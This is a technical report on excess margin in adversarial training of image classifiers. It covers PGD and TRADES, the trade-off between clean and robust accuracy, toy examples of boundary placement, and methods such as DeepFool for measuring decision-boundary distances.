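# Excess margin in adversarial training and the methods that try to remove it

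## What adversarial training does to a classifier

Adversarial training trains image classifiers so that small malicious changes to a picture do not change the answer. An image classifier is a function, now almost always a deep neural network, that takes a picture's colour values and outputs one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Ordinary training produces networks that are accurate on ordinary pictures but very easy to fool. An attacker who knows the network can make it misclassify almost any picture with changes too small for a person to notice. The altered picture is called an *adversarial example*. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (Yang, Kong and Kim, 2023) describes a typical fall in accuracy from about 96% to almost zero.

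Adversarial training defends a classifier against adversarial examples by generating them during training and teaching the network to label them correctly. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists distillation, feature squeezing, randomisation and input denoising as other defences, and notes that most such defences later failed against attacks adapted to them. But adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. One possible explanation is that the training pushes the borders between classes further from the training images than robustness requires, so that one class takes in regions belonging to another.

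### Logits, boundaries and margins

The last layer of a classifier outputs one number per class, the *logit*, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. (A function named softmax converts the logits into probabilities without changing their order.) For an image $x$ with true class $y$, Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, define the logit margin as the lead of the true class over its strongest rival:

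$$\phi(x) = z_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} z_k(x)$$

It is positive when the network classifies the image correctly, negative when the network misclassifies it, and zero when two classes tie. The *decision boundary* is the set of points where the top two classes tie.

The *margin* proper is a distance between inputs: how far one must move from $x$ to reach the nearest point on the boundary.

$$R(x) = \min_{\hat{x}} \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \phi(\hat{x}) = 0$$

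A network can have a large logit margin at an image but a small margin there if its logits change steeply as the input changes.

The distance to the nearest boundary point doesn't show how far away the boundary is in other directions. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training*, therefore also define a margin along a direction. For a unit vector $v$, the *directional margin* is the smallest step $|a|$ for which $x + av$ lies on the boundary. They focus on adversarial directions, which they get by attacking each image and rescaling the perturbation to unit length.

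A toy example shows how much the margin and the directional margin can differ. Suppose an input has only two numbers, and the network's logit margin is $3x_1 + 4x_2$ plus a constant and equals 1 at some image. The boundary is a straight line, and the shortest distance to it is 1/5, or 0.2. The distance is 1/3 along the first axis and 1/4 along the second. The direction (4, −3) runs parallel to the boundary, so moving that way never reaches it. The directional margins at this image therefore range from 0.2 to infinity, and a claim that a network has too much margin needs to specify a direction.

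### Norms and perturbation budgets

Most experiments on this subject use two sets of small colour images. CIFAR-10 contains photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains digits cropped from photographs of house numbers, also in ten classes. Each image in either set has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total.

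A norm is a rule for measuring the size of a change to those numbers. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one of them. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For a given norm and budget ε, the *perturbation ball* around an image is the set of all inputs within distance ε of it. In two dimensions, the ℓ∞ ball is a square and the ℓ2 ball is a disc.

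The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software commonly rescales these to run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 8/255 lets an attacker raise or lower all 3,072 values in an image at once, each by up to 8 steps. A red value of 120, for example, can become anything from 112 to 128. The usual ℓ2 budget is 0.5 on the rescaled values. An attacker could use it to shift one value by half its range, or to shift every value by about 2.3 steps. The corners of the ℓ∞ ball are much further from the original image, at an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74.

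Results under the two norms are not comparable, and the ℓ∞ setting is much more common. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones, uses 98 CIFAR-10 models from the public leaderboard RobustBench at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, but only 20 at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. For ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs, the ℓ∞ budget is 4/255.

A correctly classified image withstands every attack within the budget ε exactly when its margin, measured in the same norm, is larger than ε. *Excess margin* is margin beyond what robustness at that budget requires.

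### Training on the worst perturbation

Ordinary training adjusts the network's parameters θ to make the average loss small. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss at each image with the largest loss anywhere in its perturbation ball:

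$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximisation attacks the current network, and the outer minimisation trains the network on the resulting images. Every image gets the same ε. "Standard adversarial training" refers to this min-max objective.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so training relies on an approximation, projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point in the ball and repeats one update:

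$$x^{t+1} = \Pi \big( x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}( \nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y) ) \big)$$

Each step computes the gradient, which shows whether a small increase in each of the 3,072 values would raise or lower the loss. It keeps only the sign and moves every value by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss. Using only the sign is right under an ℓ∞ budget because, to a first approximation, the loss rises most when every value moves by the full amount allowed. The projection Π then moves any value outside the ball back to its edge. Suppose a colour value is 120 in the original image, ε is 8, α is 2 and the random start has put the value at 125. If the sign is positive, the first step takes it to 127. A second positive step would take it to 129, and the projection cuts that back to 128.

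Mądry and colleagues used 7 such steps in training on CIFAR-10 and 20 in their hardest test. The recipe has hardly changed since, and *ExGrad* (2026) trains with 10 steps (PGD-10) and tests with 20 (PGD-20), at the same budget and step size. After the last step, the network's parameters get one ordinary update, computed on the attacked images with their original labels, and the procedure repeats on the next batch. Liang and colleagues cite estimates that this takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

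Whether PGD comes close to the true maximum is partly an empirical question. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, although the end points were far apart. They considered this good evidence that no gradient-based attack would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss might exist. The fast gradient sign method needs less computation because it takes a single step of size ε. However, networks trained on its examples at larger budgets overfitted to those examples and had no resistance to PGD. For final tests, most researchers now prefer AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

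A sketch in the same paper shows how adversarial training changes the decision boundary. A straight line separates two groups of points, but it cuts through some of the squares drawn around them to represent ℓ∞ balls. A boundary that avoids every square has to bend, which requires a network with more capacity. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks learned to assign every image to one class, even though ordinary training of the same networks worked.

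### TRADES

The main alternative to the min-max objective comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split robust error, the share of images that an attacker can get misclassified, into two parts. Natural error is the share that the network gets wrong with no attack at all. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, has one term for each:

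$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ L(f(x), y) + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} \max_{\lVert x' - x \rVert \le \varepsilon} L(f(x), f(x')) \Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second penalises disagreement between the network's outputs on the clean and attacked images. The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Its weight is written 1/λ in the original paper, β in many later papers, and λ in Yang and colleagues, so λ = 6 means a weight of 1/6 in the original but 6 in Yang and colleagues.

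The true label appears only in the first term. The attack inside TRADES therefore searches for the point where the network's output differs most from its prediction on the clean image, whether or not that prediction is correct, and unlabelled images can contribute to the penalty. This difference and its gradient are both zero at the clean image, so the algorithm adds a little random noise before the first step to keep PGD from getting stuck there.

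The weight gives direct control over the balance between the two accuracies. *Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly, and *robust accuracy* is the share that it still classifies correctly under a named attack with a named budget. Zhang and colleagues varied the weight for ResNet-18, a residual network with 18 layers, on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, which is 8/255 in decimals:

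| Weight (1/λ) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As the weight increases, robustness improves less for each point of clean accuracy lost. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by about 4 points and increases robustness by 18. Raising it from 3 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by about 2 points and increases robustness by 1. In the same paper, clean accuracy on MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, fell by only a quarter of a point between the smallest weight and the largest.

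### The accuracy cost

Zhang and colleagues trained WRN-34-10, a residual network with 34 layers, each ten times the usual width, on CIFAR-10 with both ordinary and standard adversarial training. Clean accuracy, measured with no attacker present, was 95.29% after ordinary training and 85.49% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network misclassified 980 more of the 10,000 test images, making about three times as many errors as the ordinarily trained one.

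In return, the network gains robustness that ordinary training does not provide. *ExGrad* reports 85.74% clean accuracy and 51.84% accuracy under AutoAttack for standard adversarial training of the same architecture. In *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (Yi, Lai and Li, 2026), an ordinarily trained network of nearly the same design classified no images correctly under AutoAttack.

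These baselines depend on details of the training. With the same architecture and basic method, Yang and colleagues got 87.02% clean accuracy and 53.98% under AutoAttack, more than one point higher on one measure and more than two on the other. A new method that beats another paper's baseline by one point may therefore be no improvement. Clean accuracy depends even more on the dataset. Using small residual networks and standard adversarial training, Liang and colleagues measured clean accuracy of 83.50% on CIFAR-10 and 92.47% on SVHN, but accuracy under AutoAttack was similar, at 47.67% and 50.12%.

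Researchers disagree about why adversarial training lowers accuracy. Wang and colleagues describe a widely held view that it produces more complicated boundaries, which generalise worse to new images. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) proves that sufficiently flexible classifiers need to lose only an amount of order √ε on a geometric measure of accuracy. In *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) attribute the drop to excess margin, having found that adversarial training unnecessarily increases the margin along certain adversarial directions. Neither the min-max objective nor TRADES has a term that penalises margins larger than ε.

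The goal of removing that surplus has no settled name. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli write about reducing excessive margin, and Liang and colleagues write about a "moderate-inclusive decision boundary". This report uses "compact boundary" for both, though the term comes from neither paper. A compact boundary leaves only about as much margin as robustness at the stated budget requires. Its opposite, an overly inclusive boundary, encloses inputs that should belong to another class.

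## Why the boundary may move further than it needs to

After tracking how a deep network's decision boundary changes during adversarial training, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli proposed that surplus margin lowers accuracy. Every input falls in exactly one class's region, so when the boundary moves away from a photograph of a cat, the "cat" region takes over space that another class held. Moving the boundary out to a distance of ε protects the photograph from attack. Moving it further adds no protection for that photograph, because an attacker who keeps to the budget cannot reach past ε. But if a photograph of a dog lies in the extra space, the network now misclassifies it.

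Surplus margin does no harm where there are no images. Most of a 3,072-dimensional space contains nothing that looks like a photograph, so a boundary could move a long way through it without causing an error. But an adversarial attack searches for directions that lead into another class's region, and surplus margin in those directions is more likely to include that class's images.

The training loss also does not stop the boundary at ε. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in the correct class, so training on an attacked image that the network already classifies correctly still pushes the boundary outwards. *MMA Training* (2018) analysed adversarial training with a fixed ε as a form of margin maximisation for each training example.

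### The toy problem

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli also designed a small problem in which the surplus is easy to see. Each input has three coordinates and belongs to one of two classes. The classes form noisy concentric circles parallel to the $x_1x_2$-plane and are also separated along the third coordinate, $x_3$. A classifier can therefore use a point's distance from the central axis, its height, or both.

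Yi and colleagues reran the problem on a network with one hidden layer. They compared ordinary training, standard adversarial training, and their own tangent-space method, which uses the attacked versions of only some training points. Like TRADES, the error columns below separate errors made without an attack (natural) from errors made only under attack (boundary).

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Natural error | Boundary error |
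|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 56% | 0% | 44% |
| Standard adversarial | 92% | 77% | 8% | 15% |
| Tangent-space | 96% | 79% | 4% | 17% |

Standard adversarial training left an unbounded margin along $x_3$, so moving a point up or down by any amount never changes its predicted class. No finite ε requires an infinite margin, so this is excess margin. In effect, the network no longer uses $x_3$, the coordinate that separates the classes perfectly. The noise probably makes the two circles overlap when seen from above, and a network that uses only $x_1$ and $x_2$ will misclassify some points in the overlap.

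The tangent-space method kept a finite margin along $x_3$ and recovered half of the lost clean accuracy. Its boundary error is 2 points higher than that of standard adversarial training, but its natural error is 4 points lower, so its robust accuracy is 2 points higher. The unbounded margin was therefore not necessary for 77% robustness. It is unclear whether the remaining 4-point loss in clean accuracy is necessary for robustness or results from further excess margin. The gain in robust accuracy is too small to rely on, since Yi and colleagues give only one result per method.

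The toy problem proves that adversarial training can produce harmful excess margin, but it doesn't show how often this happens with photographs. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli built the problem to have one coordinate that a network could easily drop, and photographs may have many such features or few.

### One budget for every image

Liang and colleagues attribute the excess margin to using the same attack budget, ε, for every image. They observe that in ordinary training the average margin shrinks, and by the end many training and test images lie close to the boundary. In adversarial training it shrinks less, and later. Images still differ in their distance from the boundary, but standard adversarial training attacks them all with the same ε.

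When an image lies far from the boundary, its attacked version stays on the correct side. But a *boundary sample* is a correctly classified training image close to the model's current boundary, and a full-size perturbation carries it across into an area with images of another class. Training keeps the original label for the attacked version, so the boundary moves outwards to enclose it. As ε grows, more images cross the boundary and end up further beyond it. Liang and colleagues conclude that a large uniform budget is unreasonable for boundary samples and for images that the network misclassifies even without an attack. Their method, MMAT, gives such images smaller budgets.

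*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea of a crossover under the name "cross-over mixture". The paper illustrates it with a ten-step PGD attack on two groups of points. From the sixth step on, the attacked points lie among the unaltered points of the opposite class. Adversarial training has to fit both, which is very hard.

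They also looked for the mixture in a real network, with six convolutional and two fully connected layers, trained on two classes of CIFAR-10. After a warm-up on unaltered images, they added images attacked with PGD-20 and plotted the output of the seventh layer in two dimensions. The classes were clearly separate for unaltered images but heavily mixed for attacked ones. When they stopped each attack as soon as the network misclassified the image, the classes mixed much less.

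The mixing in the seventh layer is weaker evidence than it looks. The seventh layer feeds directly into the last one, which separates the classes with a flat border. Any successful attack must move the seventh layer's output across that border, so some mixing is guaranteed. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that the mixing may not appear in the original input space. An attacked image can cross the model's boundary and still be far from any real image of another class, in which case the crossing is an error for training to correct. An attacked image conflicts with a clean one only if the two are close and have different labels.

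To support their argument, Liang and colleagues ran standard adversarial training at a series of budgets, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a close variant of it on SVHN. Each attack took ten steps of size ε/4. As the training budget increased, robust accuracy rose by less and less, while clean accuracy kept falling.

That pattern fits the uniform-budget argument, but it also fits other explanations. Raising the TRADES weight on CIFAR-10 gives the same diminishing returns with ε fixed at 8/255. A larger ball is also harder to fit, so a network with limited capacity would lose accuracy even if no attacked image came near another class. To show that the uniform budget is the cause, an experiment has to change the budget for some images but not others.

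Wang and colleagues tested the effect of weaker attacks on boundary samples, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They counted an image as a boundary sample if an attack with a tenth of the usual budget, 0.8/255, could fool the network. In further training runs, they reduced the perturbation on those images to 0.8/255 or to zero. Robustness hardly changed, and a suitable perturbation improved clean accuracy. The same reductions on all the other images greatly reduced robustness. Attacking boundary samples at full strength therefore seems to contribute very little to robustness, as the uniform-budget argument predicts. However, the experiment compared accuracies, not margins, so it doesn't show that the boundary had been too far away.

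### Two images 12/255 apart

An invented example shows how a uniform budget can lead to excess margin. Images A and B belong to different classes and are 12/255 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. On the straight line between them, measured in steps of 1/255, A is at 0 and B is at 12. With ε = 8/255, A's perturbation ball covers the line from 0 to 8, and B's covers it from 4 to 12. The balls overlap from 4 to 8, so no classifier can be robust at both images.

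| Boundary at | Margin of A | Margin of B | Correct without an attack | Robust at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 6 | A and B | neither |
| 9 | 9 | 3 | A and B | A |
| 13 | 13 | none | A | A |

Moving the boundary from 6 to 9 makes A robust, but moving it further, to 13, makes the network misclassify B without adding any robustness.

To see which boundary the training objective favours, suppose that there are three images at A's position and one at B's. Suppose also that the network is very simple, so that its logit margin is a linear function of position. The lowest average loss under attack then comes from ignoring position altogether and giving A's class a probability of 3/4 everywhere:

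$$-\tfrac{3}{4}\ln\tfrac{3}{4} - \tfrac{1}{4}\ln\tfrac{1}{4} \approx 0.56$$

This classifier has no boundary on the line, so the margin of the A images in this direction is infinite. It classifies three of the four images correctly, with or without an attack. A linear classifier with its boundary at 9 would be robust at the same three images and would also classify B correctly when there is no attack. But its average loss under attack is always above 0.69, so standard adversarial training favours the classifier with the infinite margin. Something similar may explain the toy problem. If the gap between the classes along $x_3$ is narrower than 2ε, relying on $x_3$ can give a higher loss under attack than ignoring it.

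A more flexible network can instead give A's class a probability of 0.99 at positions below 4, 0.75 from 4 to 8, and 0.01 beyond 8. The correct class still has a probability of 0.75 at the worst point in A's ball and 0.25 at the worst point in B's, so the average loss is again 0.56. No classifier can do better, because whatever probability it gives A's class at a point in the overlap, an attacker can use that point against both images. This network has its boundary at 8, classifies all four images correctly and is robust at three of them.

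The min-max objective therefore gives the compact boundary and the infinite margin the same score. In this example, a uniform budget permits excess margin but doesn't require it, and whether it appears depends on how flexible the network is. The same thing may have happened when Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD and got networks that assigned every image to one class.

If A and B were more than 16/255 apart, their balls would not overlap, and a single boundary could be robust at both. The example therefore matters for photographs only to the extent that images of different classes lie within 16/255 of each other.

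### Too far or too complicated

Papers on this subject often merge the claim that adversarial training puts the boundary too far from the images with the claim that it makes the boundary too complicated. Liang and colleagues argue that margins are too large, but in the caption of their main diagram they say that an adversarially trained model needs a much more complicated boundary to memorise its adversarial examples. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to complicated boundaries and cite, among others, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, whose central finding is about margin. In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, Wang and Liu (2025) describe overly complex boundaries as the current consensus, though they trace the complexity to over-learning the images on which the defence fails.

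The claims lead to different predictions. If the boundary is too far away, directional margins should exceed ε, and the network should misclassify clean images that lie inside a neighbouring class's enlarged region. Moving the boundary closer should then recover accuracy with little loss of robustness. Even a perfectly flat boundary can be too far from one class, since shifting it does not change its shape.

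If the boundary is too complicated, it should bend more sharply than the boundary of an ordinarily trained network. Its errors should fall mainly on new images, because the twists that fit the training images don't match the true border between classes. The remedy would be to smooth the boundary or train on more data. Such a boundary might still lie barely more than ε from every training image.

Measurements near the images support the idea that adversarial training moves the boundary farther away, but not that it makes the boundary more curved. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) took ResNet-18 networks with ordinary training on CIFAR-10 or SVHN and trained them for a few more epochs on adversarial examples. Cross-sections through the images showed that the boundary had moved away and become flatter. They also measured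 the curvature of the loss around 100 test images, using the eigenvalues of its second-derivative matrix, and found that it had decreased strongly.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the boundary more thoroughly. For each of 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the direction in which the boundary is closest, then for the closest direction at right angles to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. They measured distances in the ℓ2 norm and, for 50 of the images, curvature at boundary points. Adversarial training increased the distances and reduced the curvature. The training method affected both much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did.

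Distance and curvature are not independent, however. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues approximate the loss around an image by a quadratic function with gradient $g$ and largest curvature $\nu$. If the loss has to rise by $c$ before the network misclassifies the image, the smallest successful perturbation $r^*$ satisfies

$$\lVert r^* \rVert \ge \frac{\lVert g \rVert}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{\lVert g \rVert^2}} - 1\right)$$

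With $\lVert g \rVert = 1$ and $c = 1$, the guaranteed distance is 0.5 when the curvature is 4, and it approaches 1 as the curvature falls to zero. Flattening the loss is therefore one way to move the boundary away from the input, and the same change may produce both a flatter boundary and a larger margin.

They used this relation to build a defence, CURE, which penalises curvature directly instead of training on adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, CURE lowered ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 94.9% to 81.2% and raised its accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255 from zero to 36.3%. Standard adversarial training gave 79.4% clean accuracy and 43.7% under the same attack. CURE thus lost almost as much clean accuracy as adversarial training, even though it made the loss flatter. This is hard to reconcile with the view that accuracy falls because the boundary bends more around the images.

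These results don't refute the complexity claim. Paiton and colleagues examined only correctly classified images, and the fragmented regions that Wang and colleagues describe would show up mainly around misclassified ones. A boundary can also be flat at each point and still have a complicated layout, and in most cases Paiton and colleagues found more classes around an image after adversarial training. They compared distances in an adversarially trained network with those in an ordinary one, not with ε, so the distances don't prove that there is excess margin.

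Direct evidence for extra complexity comes from small artificial problems. *The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025) uses a two-dimensional dataset with two classes and a network of about 1.3 million parameters. Training on all the points made the boundary curve more around the hard points than training on the easy points alone did, and it made the network less robust at the easy points. The experiment compares two sets of training points rather than ordinary and adversarial training, so it bears on adversarial training only if attacked images behave like hard points.

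Some of the extra complexity may also be necessary. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) compares three small networks after ordinary training with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each point the label of the closest training point and so keeps its boundary well away from the data. The networks had much simpler boundaries and were much less robust. Nakkiran, whose work *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* summarises, proved for one particular problem that every linear classifier satisfies

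$$\text{robust risk} + (\text{standard risk})^{\gamma} \ge 1$$

for some positive γ, where the two risks are the error rates with and without an attack. A linear classifier that makes almost no ordinary errors on this problem therefore fails under almost every attack. Nakkiran concluded that robustness conflicts with simplicity, and that accuracy drops because the classifier is not complex enough. On that view, accuracy falls because the boundary is too simple.

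The same paper's theorem limits how far the boundary can move when the classifier is completely flexible. For two classes, the best boundary under attack stays within a constant times ε of the best boundary without an attack if the latter is smooth, and within a constant times √ε if it has corners. This does not rule out large excess margins for photographs, because the theorem assumes that data occur everywhere, with no empty space for the boundary to move through. In the smooth case, the constant also typically grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. For CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255 and 3,072 dimensions, ε times the number of dimensions is about 96, on a scale where a colour value can change by at most 1.

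In the clearest experiment with photographs, Wang and colleagues varied the perturbation on boundary samples, but their results fit two explanations. Smaller perturbations on those images could improve clean accuracy by letting the boundary move closer to them. Wang and colleagues prefer the explanation that full-strength perturbations act as noise and complicate the boundary for no benefit. Deciding between the two would require measuring the margins of the same networks before and after the change.

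## Measuring how much margin a trained network has

For a linear classifier, a formula gives the exact margin of an image. Computing it for a deep network is NP-hard and, in practice, infeasible for networks of useful size, so researchers search for a boundary point close to the image and record its distance from the image.

### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, designed a fast search that later studies of margins adopted. It treats the network as linear around the current point, moves to the border that the linear version would have, and repeats until the predicted class changes. Let $g_k(x)$ be the lead, in logits, of the class predicted for the original image over another class $k$. Each iteration works as follows:

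1. For every other class, compute the lead $g_k(x_i)$ at the current point and the gradient of that lead.
2. Divide each lead by the length of its gradient. This is the distance to the border with that class if the network were linear.
3. Pick the class $l$ with the smallest distance and move straight to its border:

$$x_{i+1} = x_i - \frac{g_l(x_i)}{\lVert \nabla g_l(x_i) \rVert_2^2} \, \nabla g_l(x_i)$$

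4. Stop if the predicted class has changed. Otherwise, repeat from the new point.

The steps often end on the border rather than beyond it, so DeepFool multiplies the total movement by 1.02. The length of this scaled movement is the estimated margin.

An invented network has two inputs, and an image sits at (0, 0). The predicted class leads class B by $1 + s + 0.2s^2$, where $s = 3x_1 + 4x_2$, and leads class C by $0.6 + 2x_1$. C has the higher logit at the image, but B's border looks closer. Dividing each lead by the length of its gradient gives an estimated distance of 1/5 = 0.2 to B's border and 0.6/2 = 0.3 to C's, so DeepFool moves towards B.

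| Step | Lead over B before the step | Length of gradient | Distance moved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 5.00 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 3.00 | 0.067 | 0.267 |
| 3 | 0.022 | 2.33 | 0.010 | 0.276 |

The first step falls short because the lead shrinks more slowly than the linear version predicts. After the third step the point is still just on the original side of the boundary. The factor of 1.02 then moves it across, at a distance of 0.282 from where it started, compared with a true margin of 0.276.

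For ℓ∞ margins, DeepFool divides the lead by the sum of the absolute values in the gradient and moves every input by the same amount. The first step above would be 1/7, or 0.143.

On one CIFAR-10 network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured an average perturbation of 2.3% of the image's ℓ2 norm with DeepFool and 12% with the fast gradient sign method. Part of the gap arises because the fast gradient sign method used one step size for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. A slower method that searched separately for each image gave 2.4%, but took more than 50 seconds per image, compared with about one second for DeepFool. The choice of method can also change a conclusion. When the researchers trained the same network further on fast-gradient-sign examples, the fast gradient sign method overestimated the gain in robustness and missed an initial loss that DeepFool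 detected.

### Upper and lower bounds

A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the margin. If an attacked image 10/255 away has a different predicted class, the boundary must cross the straight line between the two images, so the margin is at most 10/255. But a closer boundary point may lie in a direction the attack never tried. DeepFool takes the step that looks best at each point, and its designers acknowledge that it may not find the smallest perturbation. A weak attack therefore overestimates margins and can make a network appear to have excess margin when it has none.

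Stronger minimum-distance attacks reduce this error. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) also moves to linear approximations of the boundary, but it biases each step back towards the original image. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) found that FAB reliably reaches a locally closest boundary point given enough iterations. A closer point may still exist elsewhere, and each iteration takes more computation as the number of classes grows. Because every attack gives an upper bound on the true distance, running several and keeping the smallest distance for each image can only improve the estimate.

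A lower bound needs a limit on how fast the leads can shrink. Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, use

$$R(x) \ge \min\left\{ \min_k \frac{g_k(x)}{L_k},\; r \right\}$$

where $L_k$ is the steepest gradient of $g_k$ anywhere within distance $r$ of the image. In the example above, with $r = 0.3$, the lead over B has a gradient of at most 8, so the margin is at least 0.125. Together with DeepFool's result, this puts the margin between 0.125 and 0.282. For real networks, Wu and Yu estimate $L_k$ from gradients at random points in the ball. Random points can miss the steepest one, so their figures are estimates, not guarantees.

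Margin estimates are least reliable for networks trained to have large estimated margins. Brooks and colleagues trained VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on small margins, which they estimated from a single linear step. Their best version reached 49.26% robust accuracy at 8/255 under one improved form of PGD, but only 0.13% under AutoAttack. Almost every test image therefore had a margin of at most 8/255, whatever the estimates were during training. Replacing the linear estimate with FAB in the basic version of the method lowered accuracy under the improved PGD from 14.29% to 5.40% and left accuracy under AutoAttack at zero. DyART, the training method of Xu and colleagues, reached 33.24% under AutoAttack in the same comparison. Brooks and colleagues suspect that DyART did better because it calculates more accurately how the margin changes with the network's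 parameters.

### How margins change during training

In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Mickisch, Assion and colleagues used DeepFool to track margins during training. After every epoch (one pass through the training set), they averaged the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances to the boundary over 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images. Their main example is a convolutional network trained for 40 epochs on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale clothing images.

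The boundary was very close to the images before training began. The average distance jumped in the first epoch, then fell and never returned to that peak. Overfitting doesn't explain the fall, because the distance kept shrinking while the test error was still improving.

For adversarial training, they replaced half of each batch with PGD examples. The average distance again jumped in the first epoch, then stayed fairly high, with a slight decline that started later. On MNIST it rose slightly during training, and the average ℓ2 distance was nearly twice that of the ordinarily trained network. The same architectures gave quite different margins, so a lack of capacity can't fully explain the decline in ordinary training. The adversarial experiments used only MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and didn't compare the distances with ε, so they don't show that the margin is excessive.

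An average can also hide movement in opposite directions. Xu and colleagues define the speed of the boundary relative to an image as the rate at which its margin changes during training. If $\hat{x}$ is the nearest boundary point, $\phi$ the logit margin and $\theta'$ the current rate of change of the parameters, the speed in the ℓ∞ norm is

$$s = \frac{\nabla_\theta \phi(\hat{x}) \cdot \theta'}{\lVert \nabla_x \phi(\hat{x}) \rVert_1}$$

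The numerator is the rate at which the update raises the logit margin at that boundary point. Dividing by the denominator converts this rate into a distance, so the same rate moves the boundary further where the logit margin is flatter.

They applied one step of adversarial training at 8/255 to two partly trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one with no robustness and one with 42% accuracy under PGD-20. The step moved the boundary closer to 28.8% of the correctly classified images with margins below 8/255 in the first network and 29.4% in the second, even though it used those images. Adversarial training can therefore reduce margins that are already too small while it increases others, though a single step on one batch doesn't show where the boundary finally settles.

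### Minimum and average margin

Wu and Yu studied the two usual summaries of a set of margins, the minimum and the average. They trained a linear classifier to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart, a task on which they could calculate every distance exactly. The minimum margin kept rising and the average kept falling, even after the training error reached zero. The histogram of margins moved left as training pushed the boundary away from the few closest images and towards most of the others. They found the same pattern in deeper networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using approximate distances.

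Neither the minimum margin nor the average margin is a good guide to robustness. In *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, Yang, Khanna and colleagues compared ResNet-18 networks adversarially trained with different settings. The minimum margin was almost zero in every network because a few images always lay extremely close to the boundary. The average margin did not separate the more robust networks from the less robust ones.

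A network's average margin can be a misleading measure of its robustness. After ordinary training, one of Wu and Yu's MNIST networks had an average margin of 1.01 and classified 87.52% of test images correctly under an ℓ2 PGD attack of size 2.0. Adding a penalty on steep changes in the network's output raised the average margin to 1.34 but lowered accuracy under the same attack to 26.96%. The figures for ordinary training are also inconsistent, because if 87.52% of the images had margins above 2.0, the average would be at least 1.75. Either the distance estimates are too low, or PGD missed many adversarial examples, or both.

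The average margin also doesn't show how much of the margin is excess. Suppose one network has a margin of 9/255 on every image, while another has 1/255 on half the images and 17/255 on the other half. Both average 9/255. At a budget of 8/255, the first network is robust on every image with a surplus of only 1/255, while the second fails on half the images and has a surplus of 9/255 on the rest.

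### Margins within a subspace

In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) measured how the margin depends on direction by restricting DeepFool to a *subspace*, a chosen set of directions and their combinations. For a linear classifier, the margin in a subspace is the lead divided by the length of the part of the gradient in that subspace.

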